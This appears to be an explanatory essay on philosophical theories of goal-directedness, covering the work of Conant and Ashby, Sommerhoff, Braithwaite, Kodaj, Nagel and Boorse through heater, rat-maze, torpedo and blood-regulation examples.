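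Conant and Ashby illustrated the difference with a cow. A centre in its brain increases heat production if the blood cools, which is control by error. But if icy air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already detected the cold. They called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" that serves the cow only as a reserve. That is fair for disturbances that a system can detect in advance, but error control is worth keeping for those it can't, such as the open window, which defeats the outdoor controller but not the thermostat.

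Their theorem goes further, and concerns what a regulator must be like to succeed. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as the outcomes spread more evenly over more possibilities. If a regulator sometimes responds to one circumstance in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it can always reduce the entropy by using one of the responses more often and the other less. The best regulators therefore never respond to the same circumstance in ways that lead to different outcomes. If two responses to a circumstance lead to the same outcome, one of them is unnecessary, so the simplest of the best regulators has exactly one response for each circumstance.

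Conant and Ashby concluded that such a regulator is a model of the system it regulates. Here "model" means only a rule that leads from circumstances to responses, so the outdoor controller's formula counts as one. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a goal has been reached, since the temperature of a room that was always at 12 °C would have zero entropy even if the owner wanted 20 °C.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) doubt that the theorem generalises easily, because researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. They show instead that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. This interpretation may be possible whatever the agent has inside it. Directive correlation likewise requires the response to match the circumstances,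 but doesn't require an internal model of either.

### Seconds, lifetimes and generations

Sommerhoff distinguished short-term adaptation, learning and evolution by how long before the outcome the coenetic variable occurs. One of his examples, which von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, takes from a 1974 book, involves two of these time scales. If a rat has learned the way through a maze to a food box, and an experimenter then floods the maze and drops the rat in at the entrance, it will swim to the food. Sommerhoff inferred that the rat had learned more than a chain of muscle movements, since swimming and running require different ones. He wrote that to list an animal's "responses" in different experiments is "to list the goals rather than the movements".

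The rat runs or swims depending on whether there is water in the maze when it enters, moments before it responds. Its turns depend on where the food was during training, perhaps days earlier. The food's position during training is a coenetic variable because it shaped the rat's route and, provided nobody has moved the food box, also accounts for where the food is now. If the experimenter had put the box in another corner from the start, the rat would have learned a different route to it. If the experimenter moves the box overnight, the learned route leads to the wrong place.

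In evolution, the coenetic variable lies in the surroundings of an animal's ancestors. For example, ice and snow favoured pale bears, and the Arctic is still white enough for pale fur to hide a bear from a seal. In a snowless Arctic, both the fur and its background would probably have been darker. But fur, like a stag's antlers, is not the kind of thing that can have a goal. Over such long periods, directive correlation seems to describe what a trait is for as much as what a process is directed towards. Boorse later drew on directive correlation for his theory of biological function.

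### How wide the match extends

The definition requires the match to hold only over some set of values of the coenetic variable. Sommerhoff made directive correlation a matter of degree, with a wider range of values giving a higher degree. A 3,000-watt heater, for example, could keep the room at 20 °C down to −10 °C outdoors, so its output would be directively correlated with the weather to a higher degree than that of the 2,000-watt heater.

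Comparisons are easy when one range contains the other, as here, but often neither does. For example, an outdoor controller with a 3,000-watt heater copes with −10 °C but not with an open window, while a thermostat with a 2,000-watt heater copes with an open window at 10 °C outdoors but not with −10 °C. Ashby allowed a single disturbance to have many components, including the system's starting state, so one could treat weather and windows together, and the range would be a region with several dimensions. But to rank the two systems, one would still have to decide how much weight to give an open window relative to an outdoor temperature of −10 °C.

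Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a limit on how wide a range can be. Suppose that no single response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each outcome can then occur at most once for each response, and so:

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

The law follows from the arrangement of the table alone, and no new machine could get round it. If the outdoor temperature can be 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18 °C, and the heater has only three settings, there must be at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different indoor temperatures. Settings of 1,600, 1,000 and 400 watts achieve this minimum:

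| Outdoors | Heater | Room |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 or 6 °C | 1,600 W | 18, 20 or 22 °C |
| 8, 10 or 12 °C | 1,000 W | 18, 20 or 22 °C |
| 14, 16 or 18 °C | 400 W | 18, 20 or 22 °C |

This heater succeeds in all nine kinds of weather if the goal state is anything from 18 to 22 °C, but in only three if it is exactly 20 °C. The degree of directive correlation therefore depends on how precisely we describe the goal state, even if the system stays the same. Ashby could leave this aside because he assumed throughout his book that outside considerations had already fixed which outcomes were acceptable (a cat must keep itself dry, for example, and a fish must keep itself wet). We can't assume this when defining what it is to have a goal.

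## Braithwaite: many causal routes to one end

Braithwaite started from the goal state and asked under which conditions a system would reach it, leaving open how. He set out this account in *Teleological Explanation* (1947), his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, and returned to it in a chapter on causal and teleological explanation in *Scientific Explanation* (1953).

Braithwaite wanted to know what we learn from being told that a rat runs through a maze to get food. He held that an explanation is "an answer to a 'Why?' question which gives some intellectual satisfaction". Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, complains that Braithwaite never analysed intellectual satisfaction. But his treatment of goals points to one source of it, since knowing a system's goal can help us predict what will happen.

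### The variancy

The definition uses five terms:

- *b* is the system, such as a rat;
- *e* is the system's initial state, including its hunger and whatever it has learned;
- *f* is a set of field conditions, meaning the circumstances outside the system that can affect what happens, such as which passages are open;
- *c* is the causal chain of events in the system that follows from *e* and *f*;
- Γ is the kind of event that counts as reaching the goal, such as eating the food.

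For a given system, each combination of *e* and *f* produces exactly one chain. Some sets of field conditions lead to the goal and others don't. The variancy, φ, is the class of all those that do:

φ = all sets of field conditions *f* for which the chain from *e* ends in an event of kind Γ

Behaviour is plastic if φ has more than one member. A rat's behaviour is plastic if the rat would reach the food whether or not a barrier closed the shortest passage. If it could reach the food only with every door and lamp exactly as they are now, φ would have only one member and its behaviour would not be plastic.

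Each *f* covers the whole period of the chain, so it includes any disturbance that happens halfway through. For a homing torpedo, a ship that holds its course is one set of conditions and a ship that swerves after two minutes is another. Tugby notes in *Teleology* (2024) that Braithwaite's different "initial positions" meant different environments as well as different places in one environment. Braithwaite's plasticity therefore covers many of the cases that later writers put under persistence, but it doesn't require the system to compensate for anything.

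The requirement of "more than one" is very easy to meet. Kodaj illustrates an objection by the philosopher Andrew Woodfield with a defective rat that finds the food from one starting state and wanders aimlessly from hundreds of others. Moving a single molecule gives a second starting state from which the rat also succeeds. We could make almost any behaviour look plastic by describing its starting states in fine detail and its end only roughly.

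Kodaj replies that we should describe both at the same level of detail. That answers the molecule example but doesn't settle how different two conditions must be before success in both shows much plasticity. Braithwaite's better defence is that plasticity comes in degrees. The defective rat is then only trivially plastic, because all the conditions in its variancy are nearly the same.

### When it is worth mentioning the goal

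There are two ways to find out what a variancy contains. One is to deduce it from causal laws. Suppose a torpedo travels at 20 metres per second for 300 seconds and chases a ship that is sailing directly away from it. The torpedo will catch the ship if:

starting distance ≤ (20 − ship's speed) × 300

The torpedo can catch a ship fleeing at 12 metres per second from up to 2,400 metres behind, and one fleeing at 15 from up to 1,500. An engineer who knows this, and knows how the steering works, can list the variancy before anyone fires the torpedo. Knowing also that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship doesn't help the engineer predict anything new. Salmon reports that Braithwaite thought a teleological explanation in such a case was only shorthand for a longer causal one, and of little philosophical interest.

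The other way is to learn the variancy from experience. Nobody in Braithwaite's day could calculate a rat's route from the physics and chemistry of its body, but people had watched many rats look for food. Suppose an experimenter has tested rats in a maze with a short and a long passage to the food. The rats were equally hungry and had the same training, and each ran only once, so *e* was much the same every time.

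| Conditions | Light | Short passage | Long passage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ | On | Open | Open | Food, by the short passage |
| *f*₂ | On | Blocked | Open | Food, by the long passage |
| *f*₃ | Off | Open | Open | Food, by the short passage |
| *f*₄ | Off | Blocked | Open | Not yet tried |
| *f*₅ | On | Blocked | A low wall across it | Not yet tried |

The experimenter has observed that *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ belong to the variancy. If she concludes that the rats are trying to reach the food, she will expect *f*₄ and *f*₅ to belong to it too. She can predict this without knowing how a rat's brain works, which is why Braithwaite thought the teleological explanation was worth having.

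Her evidence is better for *f*₄ than for *f*₅. Rats have coped with darkness and with a blocked passage, though never with both at once. But they might have followed the short passage from memory in the dark and need to see to find the long one, in which case they would fail in *f*₄ despite succeeding in the first three conditions. None of the tests involved a wall, so the evidence for *f*₅ has to come from elsewhere, such as rats that have climbed over other things to get food.

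Both predictions also assume that the three successes were not a coincidence. Salmon gives an example of a generalisation that is true by accident. All the apples in his refrigerator may be yellow, because he likes golden delicious, but nobody should expect a red apple put there to turn yellow. "Every rat tested so far reached the food" might be equally accidental if, say, a draught happened to carry the smell of the food to the entrance on every test day. To predict what will happen in *f*₄, the experimenter must assume that the rats' success resulted from their own state and the layout of the maze.

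Braithwaite's view of laws makes this step harder to interpret. According to Salmon, he agreed with Hume that nature contains no necessity beyond its general facts. He thought the difference between a law and an accidental generalisation lay in their roles in our thinking. A variancy can include conditions that never occur, and which of these it includes depends on which generalisations count as laws. If our thinking determines which generalisations are laws, a system's variancy depends partly on us.

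What we know affects whether a teleological explanation is useful. If physiologists worked out every step between smelling the food and eating it, "the rat is after the food" would become shorthand for those steps, as similar talk about the torpedo already is, but the rats and their variancy would be unchanged. In Salmon's account, Braithwaite saw no reason to think such a physical explanation impossible in principle.

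Usefulness for prediction can't distinguish systems with goals from systems without them. A child who has dropped a marble into a bowl from three places can predict that it will also end up at the bottom from a fourth. If the child knows no mechanics, "the marble is heading for the bottom" is as useful to them as "the rat is after the food" is to the experimenter.

An experimenter who knows a rat's goal can predict that it will arrive, but not which passage it will take if both are open. Salmon describes a similar difficulty that the philosopher Carl Hempel raised about functions in 1959. The heartbeat circulates the blood, but we can't deduce that a heart is beating from the fact that blood is circulating, because something else might be circulating it. Hempel concluded that functional analysis was at best a useful guide to research and did not explain. Salmon concludes instead that, since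 science does use such explanations, an explanation need not always be an argument that the event was to be expected.

The more plastic an animal's behavior is, the more routes it could take to its food, and the less its goal explains why it took a particular one. Braithwaite's account therefore better explains why a rat reaches its food than why it turned left on the way.

### Intentions, and why the future need not act

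According to Salmon, Braithwaite saw no problem in explaining a deliberate action by its purpose. The desire and the belief behind the action come before it, so in Braithwaite's terms they are part of the initial state.

The harder cases were those in which conscious intention seems to be absent. His examples included rats in mazes and homing torpedoes.

Each event in a Braithwaite chain depends only on earlier events and the conditions at the time. In *f*₂, a rat turns into the long passage because it is hungry, can smell the food and has met a barrier. Eating is the last event in the chain and causes none of the earlier ones.

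If the experimenter snatched the food away at the last moment, the rat was still running for it, because the variancy includes other conditions under which it would have reached the food. This claim is easiest to make when similar rats have often succeeded. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports that the philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories. The label points to their difficulty with goals that are rarely or never reached, which Israel Scheffler had already raised as an objection to Braithwaite.

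### Success without adjustment

Sommerhoff's directive correlation requires a system's response to vary to fit the circumstances, whereas Braithwaite's plasticity requires only that the system would reach the goal in more than one set of circumstances. The maze shows how much difference this makes. The table gives the outcome for each passage a rat might take when the light is on.

| | Rat takes the short passage | Rat takes the long passage |
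|---|---|---|
| Short passage open (*f*₁) | Food | Food |
| Short passage blocked (*f*₂) | Dead end | Food |

One rat takes the short passage to the food unless it is blocked, and then takes the long one. Another takes the long passage out of habit, whether or not the short one is blocked. Both reach the food in both conditions, so they are equally plastic with respect to those conditions. Salmon describes plasticity as trying another means when the first is frustrated, which only the first rat does. The variancy is defined in terms of conditions, and several conditions can lead to the goal by a single route.

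Sommerhoff's definition excludes the second rat because its response never changes. Taken strictly, the definition also excludes the first rat, which could have reached the food by either passage in *f*₁. Braithwaite's definition, like Ashby's condition, allows for such a choice.

If, as a third condition, the experimenter opens the short passage and blocks the long one, the first rat still gets its food and the second doesn't, so the first rat's variancy is larger. In cases like this, a follower of Braithwaite can detect inflexible behaviour by trying more conditions, without adding to the definition.

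This doesn't always work. A ball released at the top of a sloping board studded with pins bounces from pin to pin and drops into a tray that runs along the whole lower edge. If we rearrange the pins, the ball takes a different route and still ends up in the tray. The variancy contains every arrangement that lets the ball through, which could easily be thousands. By Braithwaite's definition the ball is highly plastic with respect to reaching the tray, and it even gets there by many routes.

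Sommerhoff can supply what is missing, which is a comparison with what would have happened if the system had responded differently in the same conditions. Suppose the ball bounces left off a certain pin in one arrangement and right off it in another. It would still have reached the tray if it had bounced the other way each time, so neither bounce suits its arrangement better than the other would have. A rat that entered the short passage in *f*₂, however, would have come to a dead end. Trying more arrangements won't reveal this difference, because the variancy depends only on whether the system succeeds in each one.

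### Kodaj's irreducible goals

Braithwaite used plasticity to show that talk of goals requires no mysterious causes. Kodaj has put the same idea to nearly the opposite use. He wants to define the kind of goal that modern science supposedly abolished, which he calls "spooky teleology", because people can't sensibly deny that something exists unless they know what it would be. The definition has to use concepts that present-day metaphysicians understand, and it has to describe something whose existence most physicalists would reject. (Physicalists hold that everything is ultimately physical.)

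Kodaj first defines goals in general, saying that a thing has the goal of reaching a state G if it has a plastic and persistent disposition to reach G. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break if someone drops it. Plasticity, which Kodaj takes from Braithwaite's 1947 address, means reaching G from a wide variety of starting points, so that moderate changes in the starting point make virtually no difference to the outcome. Persistence, which he takes from Nagel, is the tendency to correct course when obstructed.

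Requiring persistence as well as plasticity excludes some systems that would otherwise count as goal-directed. A marble released anywhere on the side of a smooth bowl rolls to the bottom, so its behaviour is plastic. But if we put barriers inside the bowl, like the walls of a maze, the marble gets stuck behind one, while a rat would look for a way round. Kodaj concludes that the marble has no goal.

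The ball on the pinboard is harder to exclude in this way, because it gets past the pins. A wall across the whole board would stop it, but a high enough wall would also stop a rat. A better reason to exclude the ball is that it doesn't correct its course when a correction is needed. Kodaj's phrase "course-correct" suggests this, but his barrier test depends only on whether the marble gets through.

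To rule out gravity, he also requires that the disposition be one that something could obstruct. The Sun would attract the Earth wherever the Earth was, and nothing could shield the Earth from the pull, so one might say that the Sun persists in attracting it despite every obstacle. Kodaj answers that this is only vacuously true, like the claim that all unicorns love jazz, because there are no obstacles to gravity for the Sun to overcome.

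So far the definition doesn't specify what produces the disposition, and a homing torpedo satisfies it. Teleology becomes spooky when the disposition also can't be reduced to the properties of the thing's parts or of other things. The torpedo's disposition can be reduced this way, because its sensors, rudder and motor account for everything it does. Physicalists would say the same of a rat's tendency to find food, which they would explain by its nerves and muscles.

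Only this second condition makes the definition non-reductive. Kodaj sees it as an advantage that people who believe in irreducible goals and people who don't can agree on the first condition and argue about the second. He thinks the outcome will depend on whether organisms, minds or societies are strongly emergent, meaning that they have properties that no facts about their parts could explain. He says that arguments for emergence "are not hard to come by" and concludes that robust teleology may be more viable than it seems.

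Braithwaite's distinction between knowing a variancy from experience and deducing it from physical laws suggests caution about calling plastic behaviour irreducible. In 1953, people knew from experience that rats reach food in many conditions, but could not deduce this from physics. That inability reflected the state of physiology and did not support the view that the rats' disposition was irreducible. The same holds for any plastic behaviour that scientists can't yet explain.

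Kodaj also considers an extreme case, in which the disposition doesn't reduce to anything, even to other properties of the thing that has it. A rat with such a disposition would turn left in one condition, turn right in another and climb a wall in a third. Nothing would underlie these tendencies, and they would have only one thing in common, which is that they end at the food. Kodaj infers that the goal would then be part of what makes the disposition the one it is, and in that sense would ground the behaviour that leads to it. The inference depends on nothing else unifying the tendencies, whereas in an ordinary rat a sense of smell and a memory of the maze can unify them.

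## Nagel: goal-directedness as a property of a system's organisation

Braithwaite's variancy covers the conditions in which a system would reach its goal, but not whether it would have to adjust to get there. The philosopher Ernest Nagel made adjustment part of the definition of goal-directedness. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he described a goal-directed system as one whose parts make up for changes in one another. He returned to the idea in two lectures at Columbia University in 1977 and named it the system-property view, because it treats goal-directedness as a property that a system has through the organisation of its parts. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, thinks Nagel endorsed this view because it extended beyond biology to other sciences, including physics.

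### The definition in state variables

Tugby sets out Nagel's 1961 definition in *Teleology*. It concerns a system S in an environment E, and a goal state G that S is in or could be in. The parts of S that make a causal difference to G are A, B, C and so on. Nagel wrote their states as Ax, By and Cz, where x, y and z can change. The state of the whole system at any moment is therefore a combination (Ax By Cz), and only some combinations produce G.

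A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take S out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. A system in G is "directively organized" towards it if:

- a change in any one of the variables would take the system out of G if the others kept their values;
- after such a change, the other parts would change in such a way that the system would later still be in G, or on its way back to it;
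- the variables are independent, so that the value of one at a given moment doesn't determine the values of the others at that moment.

The heated room can illustrate this if we give it three parts. A is a wood stove that someone feeds by hand, and B is an electric heater, both measured in watts. C is the heat the room loses for each degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors. A vent controls C, which is 100 watts per degree with the vent shut and 200 with it fully open. A thermostat turns the heater down when the room gets too warm, and opens the vent if that isn't enough. When it is 10 °C outdoors, the room settles at:

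indoor temperature = 10 + (A + B) ÷ C

The goal state is 20 °C, so it occurs whenever A + B = 10 × C. The room starts with the stove at 400 watts, the heater at 600 and the vent shut. The table shows what happens when the stove's output changes.

| Stove (A) | Room if only the stove changed | Heater's new output (B) | New heat loss per degree (C) | Room after all the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
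| 0 W | 16 °C | 1,000 W | 100 W | 20 °C |
| 400 W (start) | 20 °C | 600 W | 100 W | 20 °C |
| 700 W | 23 °C | 300 W | 100 W | 20 °C |
| 1,500 W | 31 °C | 0 W | 150 W | 20 °C |
| 2,500 W | 41 °C | 0 W | 200 W | 22.5 °C |

Changing the heater or the vent alone would also take the room off its target temperature. With the stove still at 400 watts, setting the heater to 900 watts would bring the room to 23 °C, and opening the vent fully would bring it down to 15 °C.

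The system can compensate for any stove output from 0 to 2,000 watts. Like Sommerhoff, Nagel made the width of this range a matter of degree, and the degree can differ from part to part. If a fault held the heater at 900 watts, the vent would open until the room lost 130 watts per degree, and the room would stay at 20 °C. But if the heater failed completely, the room would cool to 14 °C, because nothing else in the system can supply more heat.

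Compensating for one change does not make a system goal-directed. A visitor might happen to turn an ordinary heater down from 600 to 300 watts just as the stove rose from 400 to 700. The room would stay at 20 °C that time, but its parts would not be related in a way that would raise the heater to 1,000 watts if the stove went out.

So far the outdoor temperature has stayed the same. Nagel added a variable for the environment to allow for changes in it. If the outdoor temperature falls to 5 °C, A + B must equal 15 × C, and the heater's output must rise from 600 to 1,100 watts.

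Nagel's definition leaves open how the parts influence one another. A controller that measured the stove's output and calculated the right setting for the heater would satisfy it without any feedback from the room. In this respect Nagel followed Sommerhoff rather than Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. But unlike Sommerhoff, he didn't require an earlier event that affects both response and circumstance, so the change in the stove can itself make the heater respond.

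Requiring the variables to be independent rules out apparent compensation that comes only from how they are defined. Suppose someone lists the stove's output as one variable and the amount by which it falls short of 1,000 watts as another. When the output rises from 400 to 700 watts, the shortfall drops from 600 to 300, and the two always add up to 1,000. This apparent compensation is only arithmetic and would hold even for a stove in an open field. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, reports that Nagel presented independence as a routine condition for avoiding redundant descriptions of this kind.

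Nagel also wanted the goal state to be distinctive of the system and not an accidental feature of it. This is harder to apply, since the thermostat, by keeping the air at 20 °C, also keeps the mercury in a wall thermometer at a constant height under the same conditions. We would call only the air temperature a goal, but we can't explain why from the state variables alone.

### Blood that stays at 90 per cent water

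In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, the first of his 1977 lectures, Nagel used the example of human blood, whose water content stays close to 90 per cent although people drink, sweat and go without water for hours. (The figure fits plasma, the liquid part of blood, better than whole blood.) In Bedau's description, the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it, each changing its rate when the water content moves away from 90 per cent.

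Suppose, to simplify, that a person has 3,000 grams of plasma, of which 2,700 are water. A drink that added 300 grams of water would raise the proportion of water from 90 per cent to 3,000 ÷ 3,300, or about 91 per cent, until the kidneys removed 300 grams. If sweating removed 300 grams instead, the proportion would fall to 2,400 ÷ 2,700, or about 89 per cent, until the muscles released the same amount.

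Nagel now stated his criterion as three requirements, which Suppes (1980) calls reasonable in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*. The process must be plastic and persistent, and the variables that control it must be independent over their normal range. The regulation of water is plastic because the blood can return to 90 per cent water from above or below, through the kidneys or the muscles. It is persistent because the kidneys keep removing more water for as long as the person keeps drinking too much.

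Nagel expressed this as a counterfactual. If more or less water had entered the blood, he wrote, the kidneys, muscles and skin would have modified their activity "appropriately". A person who neither drank nor sweated much this morning therefore still has a goal-directed system for regulating water. "Appropriately" must mean only "in whatever way would bring the blood back towards 90 per cent water", because the definition would be circular if it meant "in the way that serves the body's goal".

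Nagel called this independence "orthogonality". As Bedau explains it, each variable could take any value in its normal range, whatever values the others had at the time. Water intake and the kidneys' rate meet this requirement because the laws of nature alone don't tie them together. People with diabetes insipidus, for example, pass large amounts of dilute urine even when they are short of water, so a mismatch is physically possible. In a healthy person, the kidneys' rate does depend on water intake, because hormones and nerves connect the two.

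The independence requirement, like Sommerhoff's version, was meant to exclude systems such as a marble in a bowl. Nagel feared that without it "goal-directed" would apply to almost every process and become superfluous. Suppes (2012) presents independence as a problem that Nagel had not discussed in 1961, though Tugby includes it in the 1961 definition. Either way, it was more prominent in 1977.

Bedau understands what independence means but finds it unclear which variables must be independent of each other. In the blood example, the requirement could apply to a disturbance and the response to it, such as drinking and the kidneys' rate. It could also apply to the two responses, the kidneys' rate and the muscles' rate, or to every variable that affects the water content. The choice affects which equilibrium systems the requirement excludes. Andrew Woodfield had already objected that a disturbance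 and the response to it are not independent in a working system, and Nagel answered him with the example of a steam engine's governor.

### Against intentions and programs

Nagel defended the system-property view against two alternatives. According to one of these, the intentional view, the clearest case of a goal is one that a person consciously pursues, and other cases count as goals because they resemble it. One objection is that this view doesn't cover things without intentions. Woodfield replied that our core concept of a goal involves wanting something, but that we also have a broader concept, which applies to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting.

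Nagel tested this on the tadpole. If an inner state represents the frog that the tadpole will become, it presumably consists of genetic material, and he saw no useful sense in which genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees that a tadpole's growth isn't much like the deliberate pursuit of a goal, but adds that Woodfield could still be right to suggest that talk of goals in biology is partly anthropomorphic. Someone might call the growth goal-directed because it reminds them of human striving, even if the likeness is slight.

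If Woodfield says that the genetic material is like a desire because both lead to one result by various routes and despite obstacles, the likeness consists of plasticity and persistence, which Nagel's criterion already includes. To differ from Nagel's account, the intentional view needs a likeness between the inner states themselves. Suppes thought that extending the human model would require a formal similarity to human behaviour, like the one anatomists find between the eyes of different species.

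The program view came from the biologist Ernst Mayr. He held that a process is goal-directed if a program guides it to an end point, and his main example of a program was the set of instructions in an organism's DNA. Nagel had several objections:

- **Some programmed processes have no goal.** When a doctor taps below the kneecap, the leg kicks. The nervous system produces the kick in a fixed way, but if someone holds the leg down, the reflex doesn't try anything else. It lacks persistence.
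- **Mayr's boundaries are unstable.** He excluded processes that reach an end automatically, which he called "teleomatic". Nagel argued that a consistent use of this rule would also exclude the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.
- **Open and closed programs are hard to tell apart.** A closed program has fixed instructions, whereas learning can modify an open one. Nagel thought the general idea clear enough but difficult or impossible to apply in practice.
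- **Nobody identifies goals by reading programs.** We can't observe the program behind most processes, yet we judge reliably that they are goal-directed. The judgement must therefore rest on something else, which Nagel took to be behaviour.

The knee jerk shows that having a program is not sufficient for having a goal, but it is an awkward example because the same reflex helps people stand. It makes the thigh muscle contract whenever something stretches it, which helps to keep the knee from buckling. The kick in the doctor's surgery lacks persistence, but the reflex may be part of a system for standing upright that has plenty of it. Nagel could answer that this supports him, since we have to find the goal by looking at how the larger system behaves, not at whether a program exists. Rosenblueth and colleagues had denied that the clock had a purpose, so Mayr could have given up that example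 without much loss.

Nagel relied most on the argument from how we recognise goals. An observer can change how much water an animal drinks and find that the water content of its blood returns to the same level, without knowing what the kidneys do. Tugby points out that this matters for Nagel's theory of functions, which defines a part's function by its contribution to a goal. The theory would be circular if we had to know the functions of the parts before we could identify the goal.

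Okasha replies that the argument confuses how we tell that something is goal-directed with what makes it so. We may well usually find out by watching the process, but being goal-directed could still consist in having a program. People could recognise water long before they knew its chemical composition, and this doesn't show that water is something other than H₂O.

This reply defeats the argument if the argument is about the nature of goals. It is weaker if Nagel was explaining what people mean when they call a process goal-directed. People used the idea competently before anyone had heard of genetic programs, so programs can hardly be part of its ordinary meaning. According to Suppes, one of Nagel's objections was that definitions of goal-directed processes don't normally mention programs. But a theory of what people mean doesn't settle what goal-directed processes have in common.

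The argument is also a problem for Nagel's own view. Orthogonality concerns a system's organisation, which an observer usually can't infer from its behaviour either. Someone who saw only a temperature record could not tell whether separate parts were compensating for one another or a single physical law was restoring an equilibrium. If the difficulty of observing a program counts against the program view, the difficulty of observing that variables are independent should count against the system-property view. Nagel's knee-jerk example is a better argument, because it concerns what a goal-directed process must be like rather than how we find out about it.

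Suppes notes in his review that the two views are not inconsistent, and both could be true of the same process. A genetic program might be what makes an embryo's development plastic and persistent, much as a computer program might control the heater and vent in the three-part room. Mayr and Nagel would disagree about systems that have one feature without the other. Mayr would say that a system with a rigid program has a goal and that a plastic and persistent system without a program does not, and Nagel would say the reverse.

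### Can we say the same thing without mentioning goals?

Nagel thought that a teleological explanation and its non-teleological equivalent assert the same thing with different emphasis. The teleological one directs attention to the consequences of a part or process, and the other to the conditions under which the system keeps working. If that is right, biology can use teleological language without needing its own logic.

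A common example is "The function of gills in fishes is respiration." Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, sets out how Nagel would unpack it as a short argument:

- Fish with their characteristic organisation respire in water that contains dissolved oxygen.
- If such fish had no gills, they would not respire even in that water.
- Therefore, such fish have gills.

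The conclusion follows from the premises, which suited Nagel. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), he was sympathetic to teleological explanations but favoured the classical deductive model of explanation. The second premise also deals with Hempel's worry that something else might do the same job as gills, because it rules out any substitute for them in fish organised in this way.

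However, the argument depends on what "characteristic organisation" includes. If it includes gills, the conclusion only repeats part of the premise. If it doesn't, the second premise needs independent support, because some fish also take in oxygen through their skin or lungs. Physiologists can supply that support for a particular species only by studying how it breathes.

Even a sound argument of this form may not explain why something is there. A candle burns in a closed jar only if the jar contains oxygen, so we can infer from a burning candle that there is oxygen in the jar, but the flame isn't the reason the oxygen is there. According to Suppes's review, Nagel accepted that functional explanations are not causal. His restatement gives us a reason to believe that fish have gills, but it doesn't explain how they came to have them.

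Ayala agreed with Nagel that the restatement keeps the explicit content of the original, but he thought it lost two things that a teleological explanation implies. One is that the system is directively organised. The candle argument has the same form as the argument about gills, but nothing in the jar adjusts to keep the candle supplied with oxygen.

Nagel can restore this. When the oxygen in the water falls, many fish pump water over their gills faster. We can add that fact to the restatement, along with others about how the fish would respond to changes in its body or surroundings, without mentioning a goal. Nagel designed his definition of directive organisation for this purpose. The short argument about gills needs the definition to be complete, but it remains non-teleological when the definition is added.

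Ayala also argues that a teleological explanation of gills implies that they came to exist because they serve for respiration. Neither the short argument nor the state-variable definition includes this claim, since both describe only how a fish works now. A biologist could add that ancestral fish with better gills left more offspring. That doesn't mention goals either, but it adds a claim about history, which is much more than a change of emphasis.

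Ayala thought it irrelevant that other words could always express what a teleological explanation implies. He quoted Nagel's remark that an explanation's value depends on its role in inquiry and in communicating ideas. Mayr (1974), in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis*, likewise reports that many biologists think something important is lost without teleological language. These are reasons to keep the language, but they don't show that it describes facts that causal statements can't.

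Statements about goals are easier to restate than statements about functions, because they imply nothing about history. "The heating system is directed towards 20 °C" becomes a set of statements about what the heater and vent would do if the stove, the weather or one of the parts changed. These statements support the same predictions, and they would be equally true of a system put together an hour ago or formed by accident.

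Nagel's account may leave something out if a goal is a standard that a system ought to meet. Suppose the thermostat's dial is bent, so that it reads 20 °C but the system holds the room at 25 °C. Nagel's definition makes 25 °C the goal state. Bedau objects that a defective system would then count as directed to the wrong goal. One answer is that the thermostat's function is to keep the room at 20 °C, while the system is in fact directed towards 25 °C. This preserves Nagel's account of goals, but we then can't use that account alone to determine when a system has gone wrong.

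Non-teleological explanations can also be restated in teleological language, so such language does not prove that a system has a goal. Suppes notes Nagel's point that physicists can put classical mechanics in teleological form by using extremal principles, according to which a system develops so as to minimise or maximise some quantity, but nobody concludes from this that planets have goals.

In 1961, Nagel doubted whether there was always an objective difference between systems with goals and systems without them. He recalled that people before Newton had thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and that people dropped this view as physics improved. He wrote that it was at least an open question whether the same system could often be classified in different ways, depending on the observer's perspective and assumptions. This is more cautious than the position Okasha attributes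 to him, that goal-directedness is an objective property which marks out a natural kind.

As one example of a partial human perspective, Nagel noted that people call it natural for a corn seed to become a corn plant but merely accidental for it to become the flesh of a bird or a person. Ayala replied that this was the wrong example, because the seed's adaptations evolved for reproducing corn and not for feeding birds. Nagel could have made the same distinction without mentioning evolution, since a seed planted upside down still sends its root down and its shoot up, but nothing in it would change to ensure that a bird ate it.

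## Boorse: goals as the basis of biological function

Nagel defined a part's function by its contribution to a goal. Christopher Boorse based a theory of function, and later one of disease, on the same idea. *Wright on functions* (Boorse 1976) is a reply to Larry Wright, who held that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Boorse thought functions were "purely and simply, contributions to goals", whatever their history. To avoid circularity, he needed an account of goals that didn't mention functions, and he took one from the tradition of Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel.

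### Boorse's version of Sommerhoff's definition

Grim (1977), in *Further Notes on Functions*, quotes the definition in full. A process is directed to a goal G if it is what G requires and if, had the surroundings been different within certain limits, it "would have been modified in whatever way was required for G". For example, a cat is trying to catch a bird if its movements are suited to catching the bird and would have changed as needed had the bird behaved differently.

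| Boorse | Sommerhoff | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A is what G requires | The actual response leads to G in the actual circumstance, and mismatched responses would not | Boorse does not say that G follows |
| Within some range of environmental variation | The coenetic variable has a set of possible values | Boorse mentions no earlier cause shared by response and circumstance |
| A would have changed in whatever way G required | Each value produces a response that fits the circumstance it also produces | Almost none |
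| No counterpart | The laws of nature alone must not tie response to circumstance | Boorse does not mention independence |

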